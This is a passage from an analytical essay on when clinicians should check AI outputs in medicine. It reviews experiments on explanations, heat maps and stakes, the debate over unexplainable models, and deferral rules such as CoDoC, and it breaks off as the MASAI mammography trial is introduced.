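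The second part tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming the skin disease themselves. The AI's predictions raised their accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, from 11.5%. Rationales added no further benefit, and wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation came with it. Xu and colleagues conclude that medical expertise protects doctors from persuasive errors. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a Columbia DBMI article on the version published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, Xu said that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while for less experienced users it can become part of the evidence.

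The physicians' results are weak evidence for this, though it may be true. They were right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so wrong advice could hardly reduce their accuracy further. Low accuracy can also distort the study's measure of deference, which counts people as deferential if they gave correct answers only when the AI was right. At that accuracy, a physician who ignored the AI would still answer incorrectly on both of two wrong-advice cases 78% of the time, and so could easily look deferential. Medical students appeared more deferential than physicians on the same task, which supports the conclusion, but they may have scored that way because they knew less.

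The physicians' confidence was, however, a better guide to whether they were right when they had rationales (a correlation of 0.49) than when they worked without AI (0.08). This could be valuable if doctors who feel unsure then ask a colleague, even if the rationale does not improve their first answer.

### Does the format of a rationale matter?

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared ways of presenting a language model's reasons. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases from short descriptions and scans. One group worked alone. Each of the others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis.

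Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis with little explanation. A ranked list gave no significant benefit over working without AI.

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists recognise GPT-4's errors. However, radiologists who saw it followed wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time, about as often as those who saw little explanation (25.0% or 30.6%, depending on whether the brief text with the diagnosis was correct). Much of the improvement in accuracy could have come from radiologists being somewhat more likely to follow correct diagnoses when they saw the reasoning, and from GPT-4 being right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, compared with 75%). Among cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong,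 step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage.

The ranked-list format did seem to matter. Radiologists who saw it followed a wrong first choice between 63% and 80% of the time. A list of five diagnoses may look complete and so discourage radiologists from thinking of a sixth. Many doctors would expect the opposite, since they make such lists themselves to avoid settling on a diagnosis too early.

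Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, found that the format of an explanation affected doctors' experience but not their accuracy. Twenty-two general practitioners diagnosed lung conditions with an AI's explanations shown as decision trees, flowcharts, tables or highlighted text. Decision trees required the least mental effort, flowcharts took the longest, and doctors trusted highlighted text most. But the doctors were right 97.5% of the time with a reliable AI and 95.5% with a less reliable one, so there were very few mistakes for a better format to prevent. Every doctor saw explanations throughout, so the experiment cannot show whether explanations helped.

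### Where explanations have worked

The best evidence for heat maps comes from a factory experiment reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). Siemens workers inspected 200 images of electronic products for defects. All of them saw an AI quality score and a picture of a faultless product, and some also saw a heat map of where the defect might be. In a second experiment, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. All of them saw an AI score, and some also saw a heat map.

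The heat maps raised accuracy, averaged equally over normal and abnormal images, from 88.6% to 96.3% in the factory and from 79.1% to 83.8% among the radiologists. The table below shows the catch rates and wrongful override rates that produced these gains. Its last column applies the earlier break-even formula, assuming that all errors are equally harmful and checking uses no resources.

| Reviewers | Catch rate | Wrongful override rate | Review reduces errors if the AI is wrong more than |
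|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers, no heat map | 86.4% | 6.5% | 7% of the time |
| Factory workers, heat map | 96.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% of the time |
| Radiologists, no heat map | 57.7% | 27.6% | 32% of the time |
| Radiologists, heat map | 50.8% | 17.9% | 26% of the time |

The factory workers improved in both respects, and 73.1% of those with heat maps outperformed the AI alone. They also worked just as fast, at about five seconds per image.

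The radiologists improved only because they overrode fewer correct outputs. They caught fewer wrong ones, although that difference may be due to chance. Both groups found 90.4% of lesions, so the benefit of heat maps came from correctly identifying more healthy lungs.

Even so, the heat maps seem to have done more than make the radiologists reluctant to object. Under the bell-curve model from the discussion of suspicious reviewers, that reluctance alone would have led them to catch about 45% of the wrong outputs, but they caught 50.8%. The heat maps also made the review worthwhile by one standard, because radiologists who had them scored slightly higher than the 82.2% the AI scored alone, while those without them scored lower.

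The two settings probably differ because factory workers can check a spot highlighted by a heat map more easily than radiologists can. A factory worker can compare it with the same spot on a faultless product and see that a component is missing. A radiologist must still decide whether a highlighted shadow is a lesion, without a picture of the same patient's healthy lungs for comparison.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, directly tested whether it matters how easy the AI's advice is to check. In five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. The researchers varied how hard the mazes were, how easy the explanations were to follow and how much a correct answer paid.

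In easy mazes, participants accepted wrong answers as often with an explanation as without one. In harder mazes, explanations reduced the number of wrong answers they accepted, because checking the AI's answer had become much easier than solving the maze. Simpler explanations reduced it further, and so did higher pay. In this account, accepting advice without checking is a choice about effort, much like the choice of Lijo's worker about how long to spend on each draft. (Higher stakes did not improve the junior clinicians' search for hallucinations in simulated encounters, but those stakes were imaginary, while the maze participants earned real money.)

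Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. In one such experiment, people estimated the fat or calories in a meal from a photograph, with an explanation that listed the ingredients. To check the total, they had to estimate the fat or calories in each ingredient.

### Is a quick check the only thing that matters?

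Fok and Weld go further, arguing that an explanation helps people make better decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. Whether it faithfully reflects how the AI reached that answer is, in their view, largely irrelevant. For example, a highlighted route through a maze is a good explanation, however the AI found it, because anyone can trace it and see whether it reaches the exit.

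They support this with 29 results from earlier experiments. The test was whether people and AI together outperformed either one alone, which Gaube and colleagues call synergy. In five of the 29, the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, and all five showed synergy. Of the other 24, 21 showed no synergy. The remaining three did, but so did people who saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

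The pattern is striking, but the results were already known when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification. They acknowledge that most explanations allow some checking, so it would be easy to call one verifiable because it had worked. Only one of the 29 results, on the treatment of sepsis, comes from medicine.

Measuring the effort of checking makes the argument less circular. Kayser's participants took 36.0 seconds per X-ray without an explanation and 42.8 seconds with a written rationale, so the rationale added work without replacing any. In Spitzer's experiment, case descriptions averaged 55 words and step-by-step explanations averaged 189. In both experiments, people who saw a written rationale were no better at rejecting wrong advice, as the theory predicts. The factory heat maps also fit the theory, because they improved accuracy without adding any time.

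The theory also accounts for many cases where explanations raised accuracy without helping people catch errors. Fok and Weld note that explanations tend to increase trust in an AI whether or not it is right. If the AI is more accurate than the person, trusting it more leads to more correct answers. This applies to the radiologists in Spitzer's study, whom GPT-4 outperformed on its own, and to the lay people who judged skin images.

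Kayser's "revealing" explanations are harder to fit into the theory. They did not let participants verify whether a lung had partly collapsed, but they looked wrong, which made participants doubt the AI's suggestion. Fok and Weld accept that this can happen in the best case. It did not clearly happen in Jabbour's trial, where the heat maps exposed an even stranger fault. One possible reason for the difference is that Kayser and colleagues asked after every X-ray how useful the explanation had been for deciding whether the AI was right, which kept participants' attention on that question. Faithfulness matters more here than Fok and Weld suggest, because a heat map can expose a model's reliance on bone density only if it shows that reliance accurately.

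The results from Teng's students are also hard to explain if explanations increase trust. Accurate answers with accurate explanations should then have raised the students' scores, but they did not do so significantly. The students may have already known most of the answers, or may have distrusted the AI.

Some clinical AI outputs are easier to verify than others. Links to the patient's record, like those NYU added, can make the facts in a draft quicker to check, and a radiologist can at least look at the spot where the AI suspects a lesion. But if an AI predicts that a patient will develop sepsis within six hours, no explanation lets the doctor verify the prediction before deciding whether to act on it.

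## How should an unclear explanation and high stakes change the decision to confirm?

An explanation may leave a reviewer unable to tell why the output should be right. For example, the heat map may cover half the scan, or the written rationale may mention findings that have little to do with the diagnosis. An unclear explanation can be a sign that the output is wrong, but how strong a sign depends on how often the same system's correct outputs come with equally unclear explanations.

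### How much an unclear explanation raises the chance of error

Suppose 5% of a system's outputs are wrong, and its explanations are unclear for 40% of the wrong outputs and 20% of the correct ones.

| | Explanation unclear | Explanation clear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Correct outputs | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 210 | 790 | 1,000 |
| Chance that the output is wrong | 9.5% | 3.8% | 5% |

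When the explanation is unclear, the chance of error rises from 5% to about 9.5%. When it is clear, the chance falls only to about 3.8%. About nine in ten outputs with unclear explanations are still right, because correct outputs are so much more common overall. A reviewer who rejected all of them would discard 190 correct outputs along with 20 wrong ones. Checking these outputs makes more sense than rejecting them, but checking only these would miss most of the errors, since 30 of the 50 come with a clear explanation.

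Unclear explanations accompany 40% of wrong outputs and 20% of correct ones. An unclear explanation therefore multiplies the odds of error by the ratio of these percentages, which is 2, and raises them from 1:19 to 2:19. If unclear explanations were equally common among wrong and correct outputs, the ratio would be 1 and the reviewer would learn nothing from them.

The ratio can also be less than 1. A language model may give a fluent textbook explanation for a wrong diagnosis of a common disease, but an unclear one for a correct diagnosis of a rare disease. If its explanations were unclear for 10% of wrong outputs and 20% of correct ones, the chance of error given an unclear explanation would fall to 2.6%.

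A hospital could estimate the ratio by asking staff to sort the explanations for past outputs with known answers into clear and unclear, without telling them which outputs were wrong. A precise estimate needs many wrong outputs. If 20 of 50 wrong outputs had unclear explanations, the true share could be from about 28% to 54%, which would put the chance of error after an unclear explanation between 7% and 12%.

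### Combining the explanation with the stakes

Under the cost-benefit condition described earlier, a check is worthwhile when the chance of error exceeds a break-even point, which falls as the stakes rise. The clarity of the explanation changes the decision only if that point lies between 3.8% and 9.5%. The table applies the condition to the stronger reviewer from the earlier example, who catches 70% of wrong outputs and makes 1% of correct ones wrong. It assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally harmful.

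| Harm of an error compared with the cost of a check | Break-even point | If the explanation is clear | If the explanation is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 15.5% | Don't check | Don't check |
| 20 times | 8.5% | Don't check | Check |
| 200 times | 2.1% | Check | Check |

An unclear explanation does not justify the effort of a check when little is at stake. High-stakes decisions need a check even when the explanation is clear, so a hospital should be wary of letting clinicians approve them without checking just because the AI's reasons sound good.

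The weaker reviewer, who catches 40% of wrong outputs and spoils 3% of correct ones, has a break-even point of at least 7%, however high the stakes. Only outputs with unclear explanations can be worth this reviewer's time. Checking those 210 outputs would correct 8 errors and introduce about 6, while checking all 1,000 would introduce more errors than it corrected. (If acting on a wrong output is ten times as harmful as a wrongful override, the break-even point can fall below 1%, and the hospital should check everything.)

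These figures hold only if the reviewer performs equally well whether or not the explanation is clear, and that is doubtful. In the X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues, poor explanations also made people doubt correct advice, so the weaker reviewer's small gain could easily disappear.

### Why an explanation may be unclear

An explanation may be unclear because the model's output rests on poor grounds, because the explanation method describes good grounds badly, or because the reader does not know enough to follow it. Only poor grounds make the output more likely to be wrong.

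A model can have poor grounds for its decision because the patient is unlike anyone in its training data, or because one of the readings it used was faulty. The reviewer then needs evidence that does not come from the model. Running the same software again on the same data usually adds nothing. If the AI suspects heart failure from a chest X-ray, an ultrasound of the heart is better evidence than a second look at the X-ray, because doctors and AI can misread the same images, as they did in the lung pathology trial. If a reading may be faulty, repeating the test can help. For example, a fresh blood sample can correct a falsely high potassium level caused by damage to the first sample on its way to the laboratory.

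Explanation methods can fail even when the model is right. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) compare LIME's simple formula to a straight line that can fit a curve well at one point but not everywhere.

*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, 2026) describes interviews with 14 Australian intensive care clinicians. They saw correct alerts for two patients, each with explanations from two methods. For one patient, the main factor in one explanation was the vital sign that triggered the hospital's alarm, but the other explanation did not list that sign. Such disagreements did not greatly worry the clinicians, provided the alerts were accurate, though at the bedside nobody knows yet whether an alert is accurate.

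If the explanation is unclear because of the method that generated it, the reviewer can set it aside and judge the output from the patient's readings and the system's record in similar cases. A hospital whose software regularly produces confusing explanations for correct outputs should replace the explanation method or stop displaying the explanations.

Readers who know less are probably less likely to notice an error, though the output is no more likely to be wrong. One senior nurse told Rahman's team that junior staff need explanations more than senior staff do. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn and Alikhani, 2025) found that the explanations lay people preferred varied with the person and the kind of decision. A reviewer who cannot follow an explanation should ask someone with more expertise, preferably without first telling them what the AI concluded.

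The colleague's answer also helps to identify why the explanation was unclear. If the colleague can follow it, the reviewer lacked the knowledge to understand it. If neither of them can, and the same display is often confusing in routine cases that turn out well, the explanation method is probably at fault. Otherwise, they should suspect the model.

An explanation can also seem clearer than it is. In *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, Holm (2023) warns that clinicians looking at a heat map tend to assume the model responded to whatever they themselves consider important. A radiologist who sees a fracture under the coloured area may therefore think the map is clear, even if the model was responding to a plaster cast.

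### One case with time to check and one without

The system in Rahman's interviews gives up to eight hours' warning that a patient may deteriorate. Suppose one of its alerts has an unclear explanation, and its alerts are wrong as often as the outputs in the first example. (Many real alerts are wrong more often.) The nurse has time to examine the patient, repeat the measurements and ask a senior colleague.

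Suppose this examination contradicts 80% of wrong alerts but also 10% of correct ones. If it supports the alert, the chance of error falls from 9.5% to 2.3%, and the nurse can call the doctor with some confidence. If it contradicts the alert, the chance of error rises to 46%, so the alert is still slightly more likely to be right than wrong. A patient who will deteriorate in six hours may look well now. The nurse could therefore check the patient every hour instead of dismissing the alert, since the extra checks do little harm if the alert was wrong.

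Septic shock leaves much less time. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) asked clinicians about a 54-year-old man with septic shock and several other illnesses. They also showed the clinicians mock alerts from a system that recommends a "balanced" salt solution instead of ordinary saline for certain patients with infections. Suppose this alert appears for the man, but his doctor cannot follow the explanation. The patient needs fluid immediately, and no quick test will show which solution suits him better.

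If the recommendation is right nine times out of ten, the doctor should start the recommended fluid unless something about the patient rules it out, and reconsider the choice before the next bag. Both solutions are in common use, so a wrong choice is fairly easy to change. Waiting for a second opinion would probably do more harm.

An operation would be different because the surgeon cannot undo it. Under the earlier rule for acting first, the stronger reviewer's check justified a delay only if waiting did less than 3.5% of the harm that a wrong action would do before someone reversed it. An unclear explanation raises that limit to 6.7%, which can justify a somewhat longer delay but not an indefinite one.

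### Do people check better when the stakes rise?

Clinicians report being more cautious with AI when patients are sicker. Of the 57 clinicians Darla and colleagues surveyed, 75% said they would trust AI for a stable patient, but only 44% for a critically ill one. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, participants said they checked important work more carefully and checked less when they were in a hurry. Doctors treating critically ill patients have more reason to check the AI's decisions but less time to do so.

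Wanting to check more doesn't necessarily make a reviewer better at checking. A reviewer who only objects more often, like the suspicious one in the earlier example, will catch more errors but also overturn more correct outputs.

In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) tested how stakes affected 52 online workers who diagnosed an invented bone disease in pictures of block-shaped creatures. Each participant judged 40 pictures alone and then again with AI advice, which was wrong for 12 of them. One group read that the disease was mild, and its members could earn a £1.50 bonus. The other group read that the disease was life-threatening, and its members could earn £4.50 but had to be more accurate to keep the full bonus.

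The high-stakes group took longer to decide with AI but were no more accurate. They also caught fewer of the AI's errors. When participants had been right on their own and the AI was wrong, the median participant kept the right answer 42% of the time in the low-stakes group and 33% in the high-stakes group, though this difference could be due to chance.

In Johnson's experiment, taking longer roughly tripled the odds that people in the low-stakes group would keep a right answer against wrong advice. In the high-stakes group, that benefit disappeared, but taking longer did not make people more likely to give in. The estimates therefore don't support Johnson's conclusion that people under high stakes increasingly deferred to wrong advice the longer they deliberated. The two groups also rated the task as equally important, so the experiment may not have changed how much they felt was at stake.

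Financial incentives made people more sceptical of AI in the experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026). Participants answered six hard questions about details in films, and could decline to answer. The AI advice was almost always wrong. In the experiment closest to human confirmation, with 853 people, the advice appeared automatically. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

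| | Declined to answer, no stakes | Declined to answer, with stakes | Answered correctly, no stakes | Answered correctly, with stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI advice | 35% | 39% | 27% | 27% |
| With AI advice | 1% | 7% | 7% | 14% |

The stakes doubled the accuracy of people with AI advice, but these people were still only about half as accurate as people without it. They also rarely admitted that they did not know. In a hospital, a clinician who does the same might approve a doubtful output instead of asking a colleague. The experiment cannot show whether people became better at recognising wrong advice, because so little of the advice was correct that simply trusting the AI less would probably have improved their accuracy.

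Shaw and Nave gave 450 people puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong, and let them consult an AI assistant that gave a mix of correct and wrong advice. Some participants earned money for right answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. Among those who consulted the assistant, the money and feedback raised the share of wrong advice they rejected from 20.0% to 42.3%, and lowered the share of correct advice they rejected from 12.4% to 7.8%. Participants checked the advice better, but it is unclear whether the money or the feedback was responsible, which matters because doctors seldom find out straight away whether they were right.

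Much larger rewards can do surprisingly little to improve reasoning. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Biases*, raised the stakes a hundredfold, to more than a month's income, for students in Nairobi doing reasoning tasks without AI. Response times rose by 40%, but performance improved slightly at most. One of the tasks tested base-rate neglect, the mistake a reviewer makes by assuming that an output is probably wrong because its explanation is unclear.

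Looking for outside evidence does not guarantee a better answer. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) studied people searching for information with a chatbot, 87% of whom used at least one fact-checking tool. Those who opened more outside web pages were not more accurate, perhaps because the chatbot's answer had already shaped what they looked for.

Higher stakes seem to help most when people have a good way to check the advice. Shaw and Nave's participants could work through the puzzles and received feedback. Higher pay also helped in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, where people could trace the suggested route. Johnson's participants, by contrast, faced an unfamiliar and ambiguous task. The experiments differ in too many ways to prove this, but if it is right, marking a decision "high risk" will do little unless the hospital also gives the reviewer the time and evidence to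 check it.

### May a doctor act on an output that nobody can explain?

Some outputs have no adequate explanation. A diagnostic system may contain millions of numerical settings, and examining them would not help a doctor understand how it reached a diagnosis (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025, *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*). Ethicists disagree about whether a doctor may rely on such a system if it is accurate.

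Holm distinguishes two positions. On the "Explanation View", clinicians are justified in using an output only if they have an explanation of why the system produced it. On the "Validation View", it is enough for the system to have passed the safety and reliability tests that apply to drugs and medical devices.

Holm defends the Explanation View with an example from Bjerring and Busch. An AI system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. Her doctor can tell her that the system is very accurate, but not why it predicts that this operation will work better than the alternatives. Without that reason, they cannot properly weigh the decision together. Holm limits this claim to decisions that doctors and patients should share, and allows that a doctor may sometimes rely on validated accuracy alone.

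Supporters of the Validation View point to how medicine already works. Babic and colleagues observe that doctors trust paracetamol, although scientists still do not fully understand how it relieves pain. Testing justifies that trust, along with confidence in the institutions that do it. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) call for the same approach to AI, with rigorous tests in many different populations instead of explanations for individual outputs.

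Good explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes far more tissue than other breast operations, because they believed that removing more would prevent the cancer from returning. They could have given Holm's patient this clear and sincere reason for the operation, but trials later showed that the belief was false.

Defenders of the Explanation View can reply that tests miss faults that an understandable model would reveal. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network for predicting deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower-risk than others. The prediction matched the records because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where extra treatment kept more of them alive. But a hospital that used the network to decide who could go home might have discharged the people who most needed care.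 Caruana's team preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

The other side's best answer is that the hospital would have tested the wrong thing. Accuracy at predicting deaths under existing care does not show that a system can safely decide who receives that care. A trial of the system in its intended role could have exposed the problem, although patients in the trial might have been harmed first. That risk is a good reason to look inside a model before testing it on patients, but not to require an explanation for every output afterwards.

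The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin also rejects the usual explanations, but she instead proposes using models that people can understand in the first place. As Hatherley and colleagues report, she argues that an explanation completely faithful to a model would be identical to it, so nobody would need the original, and that any simpler explanation must misrepresent the model somewhere.

Babic and colleagues agree that such models are valuable where developers can build them, but note that they are hard to build for text and images. Rudin's argument therefore seems strongest for systems such as sepsis scores, which use a short list of measurements, and weakest for systems that read scans or draft discharge summaries.

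Hatherley and colleagues defend approximate explanations. Human experts also give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement, and others rely on those reasons anyway. An approximation can still help a doctor predict how an output would change if the patient's condition changed. Holm makes a similar point about the ideal gas law, which simplifies how gases behave but still explains a great deal. The comparison sets a high standard, because scientists have tested where the gas law works and fails, which developers have rarely done for the explanations in medical software.

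Babic and colleagues don't think reliability is enough by itself either. They imagine a fully transparent system for allocating donated organs that is fair except that it gives a lower chance to anyone who drives a red sports car. People should reject this rule even though everyone could understand it. They argue that a system must also be "justifiable", which they suggest means having an acceptable ethical case for how it distributes benefits and harms. A doctor could make that case to Holm's patient by discussing the evidence for each operation and what matters to her, without claiming to know how the model reached its recommendation. But if the doctor knows of no evidence favouring the double mastectomy apart from the AI's output, the doctor is in effect asking her to trust the system's record.

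How much explanation doctors owe people may also depend on the decision. Price (2025), in *The Problem of Insincere, Post-Hoc AI Explanations*, argues that people need to understand decisions that affect procedural justice or democratic freedom, but might accept understanding many medical systems less well in return for better performance. In a 2025 review, Blackman and Veerapen find the case against unexplained AI compelling when the system acts autonomously, but not for all medical AI. Human confirmation is therefore more important when the AI's decisions are unexplained.

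For confirming individual outputs, the two views are closer than they seem. Validation gives the average error rate, such as the 5% in the first example. An explanation can show which outputs are more likely than average to be wrong, but only if someone has tested how often explanations are unclear when the output is wrong and when it is correct. Without that test, a reviewer who treats an unclear explanation as a warning is relying on an unvalidated signal, even if the system itself has passed every trial.

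## Which cases can skip the human check?

A hospital that can't check every AI output needs a rule for choosing which ones to check. The rule matters as much as the reviewer, because reviewers can't catch errors in cases they don't see. Most rules use the model's confidence score, a number that indicates how strongly the model favours its answer.

### How a system selects cases

The simplest rule is a confidence threshold like Chow's, where the AI defers whenever it is not sure enough. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* applied this to chest X-rays of patients who might have acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. The AI alone was right 84.7% of the time and physicians alone 80.8%. When the AI went first and deferred uncertain cases to a physician, accuracy was 86.9%, and the AI could decide up to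 79% of cases by itself. (The confidence intervals for 84.7% and 86.9% overlap, so the gain is uncertain.)

A threshold doesn't account for the doctor's mistakes, although the same scans can be hard for both doctors and AI. A learned deferral rule uses past cases that both the AI and a doctor have judged to estimate where the doctor is more likely than the AI to be right. It may leave an uncertain case with the AI because doctors do even worse on similar cases.

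A prediction set lists every diagnosis that the system cannot reasonably exclude. To build one, developers take past patients with known diagnoses and record the probability the model gave to each patient's true diagnosis. If that probability was at least 15% for 95 in every 100 patients, the system lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15% for each new patient. A heart recording that the model rates 97% normal gets a list with one diagnosis. If the model gives 55% to "normal" and 40% to a narrowed valve, the list has two entries and a doctor takes over.

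The list will include the true diagnosis for about 95% of patients, as long as new patients resemble past ones. Even a list with only one diagnosis can be wrong. The 95% is an average, so the figure could be 99% for a common disease and 60% for a rare one.

### CoDoC, step by step

The best-known learned deferral rule in medicine is CoDoC, which Google researchers published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. An earlier version of the paper, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022), describes the method. CoDoC works alongside an existing diagnostic AI without altering it. For each past case, it needs only the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true answer, such as a biopsy result.

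The hospital first sets the lowest score that the AI labels as cancer and decides how to weigh missed cancers against false alarms. For each score, CoDoC then estimates whether a clinician's reading would do more good than harm. The reading changes the result only when the clinician disagrees with the AI. In the invented example below, the AI labels scores of 0.5 or more as cancer, and one missed cancer counts as much as 20 false alarms.

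| AI score | AI label | What a clinician's reading would gain | What it would lose | Net gain, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | No cancer | 1 more cancer found | 150 more false alarms | −130 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | No cancer | 12 more cancers found | 60 more false alarms | +180 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | Cancer | 200 fewer false alarms | 4 cancers missed | +120 |
| 0.8 to 1 | Cancer | 10 fewer false alarms | 6 cancers missed | −110 |

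CoDoC would defer the two middle groups to a clinician and let the AI decide the others. In effect, it applies the earlier cost-benefit condition separately at each score.

The real system treats the score as continuous and smooths its estimates. Without smoothing, one or two cancers could determine whether a narrow range of scores goes to a clinician, and many different thresholds would fit the past cases equally well. Smoothing made little difference with large datasets but improved results with fewer than about 1,000 past cases.

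The AI scores each new scan, and CoDoC checks whether the score falls in the deferral range. If it does, the clinician reads the scan without the AI's opinion and so cannot follow a wrong label. If it doesn't, the AI's decision stands and nobody checks it.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on past mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had cancer. Normally two people read each scan, and a third may settle disagreements. When CoDoC deferred to this process, it matched the process's cancer detection rate, cut the number of women recalled for further tests from 48 to 41 per 1,000, and reduced human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. (The paper's headline figure is a 25% cut in false positives. Its specificities of 96.1% and 96.9% imply about 20%.)

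The team also tried the rule with five commercial systems that read chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis in Bangladesh, and it improved only three of them. For the two most accurate systems, the rule could barely improve on the AI alone even when the researchers trained it on the test answers. A hospital can run the same test on its own past cases before paying for a deferral system.

All of these results come from historical records. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) acknowledge in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* that nobody had used CoDoC in a real clinic, and the calculations assume that clinicians would read deferred scans just as they had before.

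### What has followed CoDoC

Later researchers have extended the idea to other diseases. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system for grading liver scarring that reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by between 73.7% and 92.0%.

Learned deferral has looked less effective when tested on real radiologists' readings of chest X-rays. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used 324 X-rays that several radiologists had read both with and without AI. The AI alone was 92.0% accurate, the radiologists alone were 91.9% accurate, and a rule that chose between them also scored 92.0%. Giving the rule a third option, showing the radiologist the AI's output, raised accuracy to 97.5%, and the rule then deferred 38% of cases.

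The rule did equally well when it was given only the type of abnormality in question. Much of the benefit may therefore come from learning who is best at spotting each type, such as fractures or an enlarged heart, and a hospital could write that down as a fixed list. The result needs confirmation because the dataset was small and the researchers averaged the radiologists' opinions, treating the average as a single reader's opinion.

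A bigger problem is that doctors may behave differently when they know the AI has deferred. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat invented patients, based on real cases, with respiratory failure. The AI estimated the chances of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some clinicians saw all its predictions. For others, the researchers replaced every wrong prediction, and a few correct ones, with a message that the model deferred to the clinician. The table covers only the conditions for which this rule would withhold a prediction.

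| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| All predictions, including the wrong ones | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI had deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Deferral removed the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed ones, even though the researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, making the selection far better than any real system could manage. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, despite confirming beforehand that it didn't mean that. Alternatively, the predictions still on the screen may have drawn their attention to other conditions. In that case, a system like CoDoC, which withholds its whole output, might do less harm. The extra misses were concentrated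 among clinicians who had never used such tools, but the study was too small to establish that difference.

Language models can also ask for more information before they decide or defer. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) tested all three options on synthetic cases, but could not judge whether the models deferred at the right times, because there is no clinically validated standard for that. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites evidence that medical models rarely decline to answer when doing so matters most.

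### Confident mistakes on unfamiliar patients

Any rule that skips review when the model is confident can miss a condition the model never learned. Many models divide 100% among the diagnoses they have learned, leaving nothing for other possibilities. Suppose a model trained to tell pneumonia from heart failure receives an X-ray of a lung tumour. It must still split the 100% between those two diagnoses. The split depends on how far the image lies from the boundary between them, and an unusual image can lie far to one side. The model may then report 98% confidence in pneumonia, and the case skips review.

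Suppose a system makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and its threshold sends 200 cases to a doctor, including 40 of the errors. The other ten errors go unreviewed. Then 20 patients of an unfamiliar kind arrive, and the system is confidently wrong about ten of them. The overall error rate rises only from 5% to about 6%, but unreviewed errors double from 10 to 20. Because the doctor's workload doesn't change, nothing alerts the hospital to the increase.

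Learned rules and prediction sets fail in the same way, because both assume that new patients resemble past ones. When Dvijotham and colleagues moved their mammography AI to a new American population, its accuracy fell. CoDoC still improved on both the AI and the radiologists there, even when retuned on as few as 40 local cases. But somebody has to notice that the population has changed and collect those cases. Retuning also does little for a rare kind of patient among thousands of ordinary ones.

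Adding a separate estimate of uncertainty can reduce the number of cases sent for human review. In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) added such an estimate to a learned rule for detecting fluid around the lungs. The new rule deferred 36% of patients to a human instead of 69%, with no loss of diagnostic performance.

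A more dependable safeguard is to set limits that apply however confident the system is. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, recommend deciding in advance what a system should do with inputs outside the conditions where it has proved reliable. For example, software validated only on adults should pass every child's scan to a doctor, even when its confidence score is high. They also call for monitoring after deployment, because performance can change even on familiar kinds of patients. They cite a model in the US veterans' health system whose false positives increased over the years.

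### MASAI, a trial of selective double reading

The strongest evidence that some human checks can be skipped comes from the Swedish MASAI trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard mammography screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or screening with AI support.

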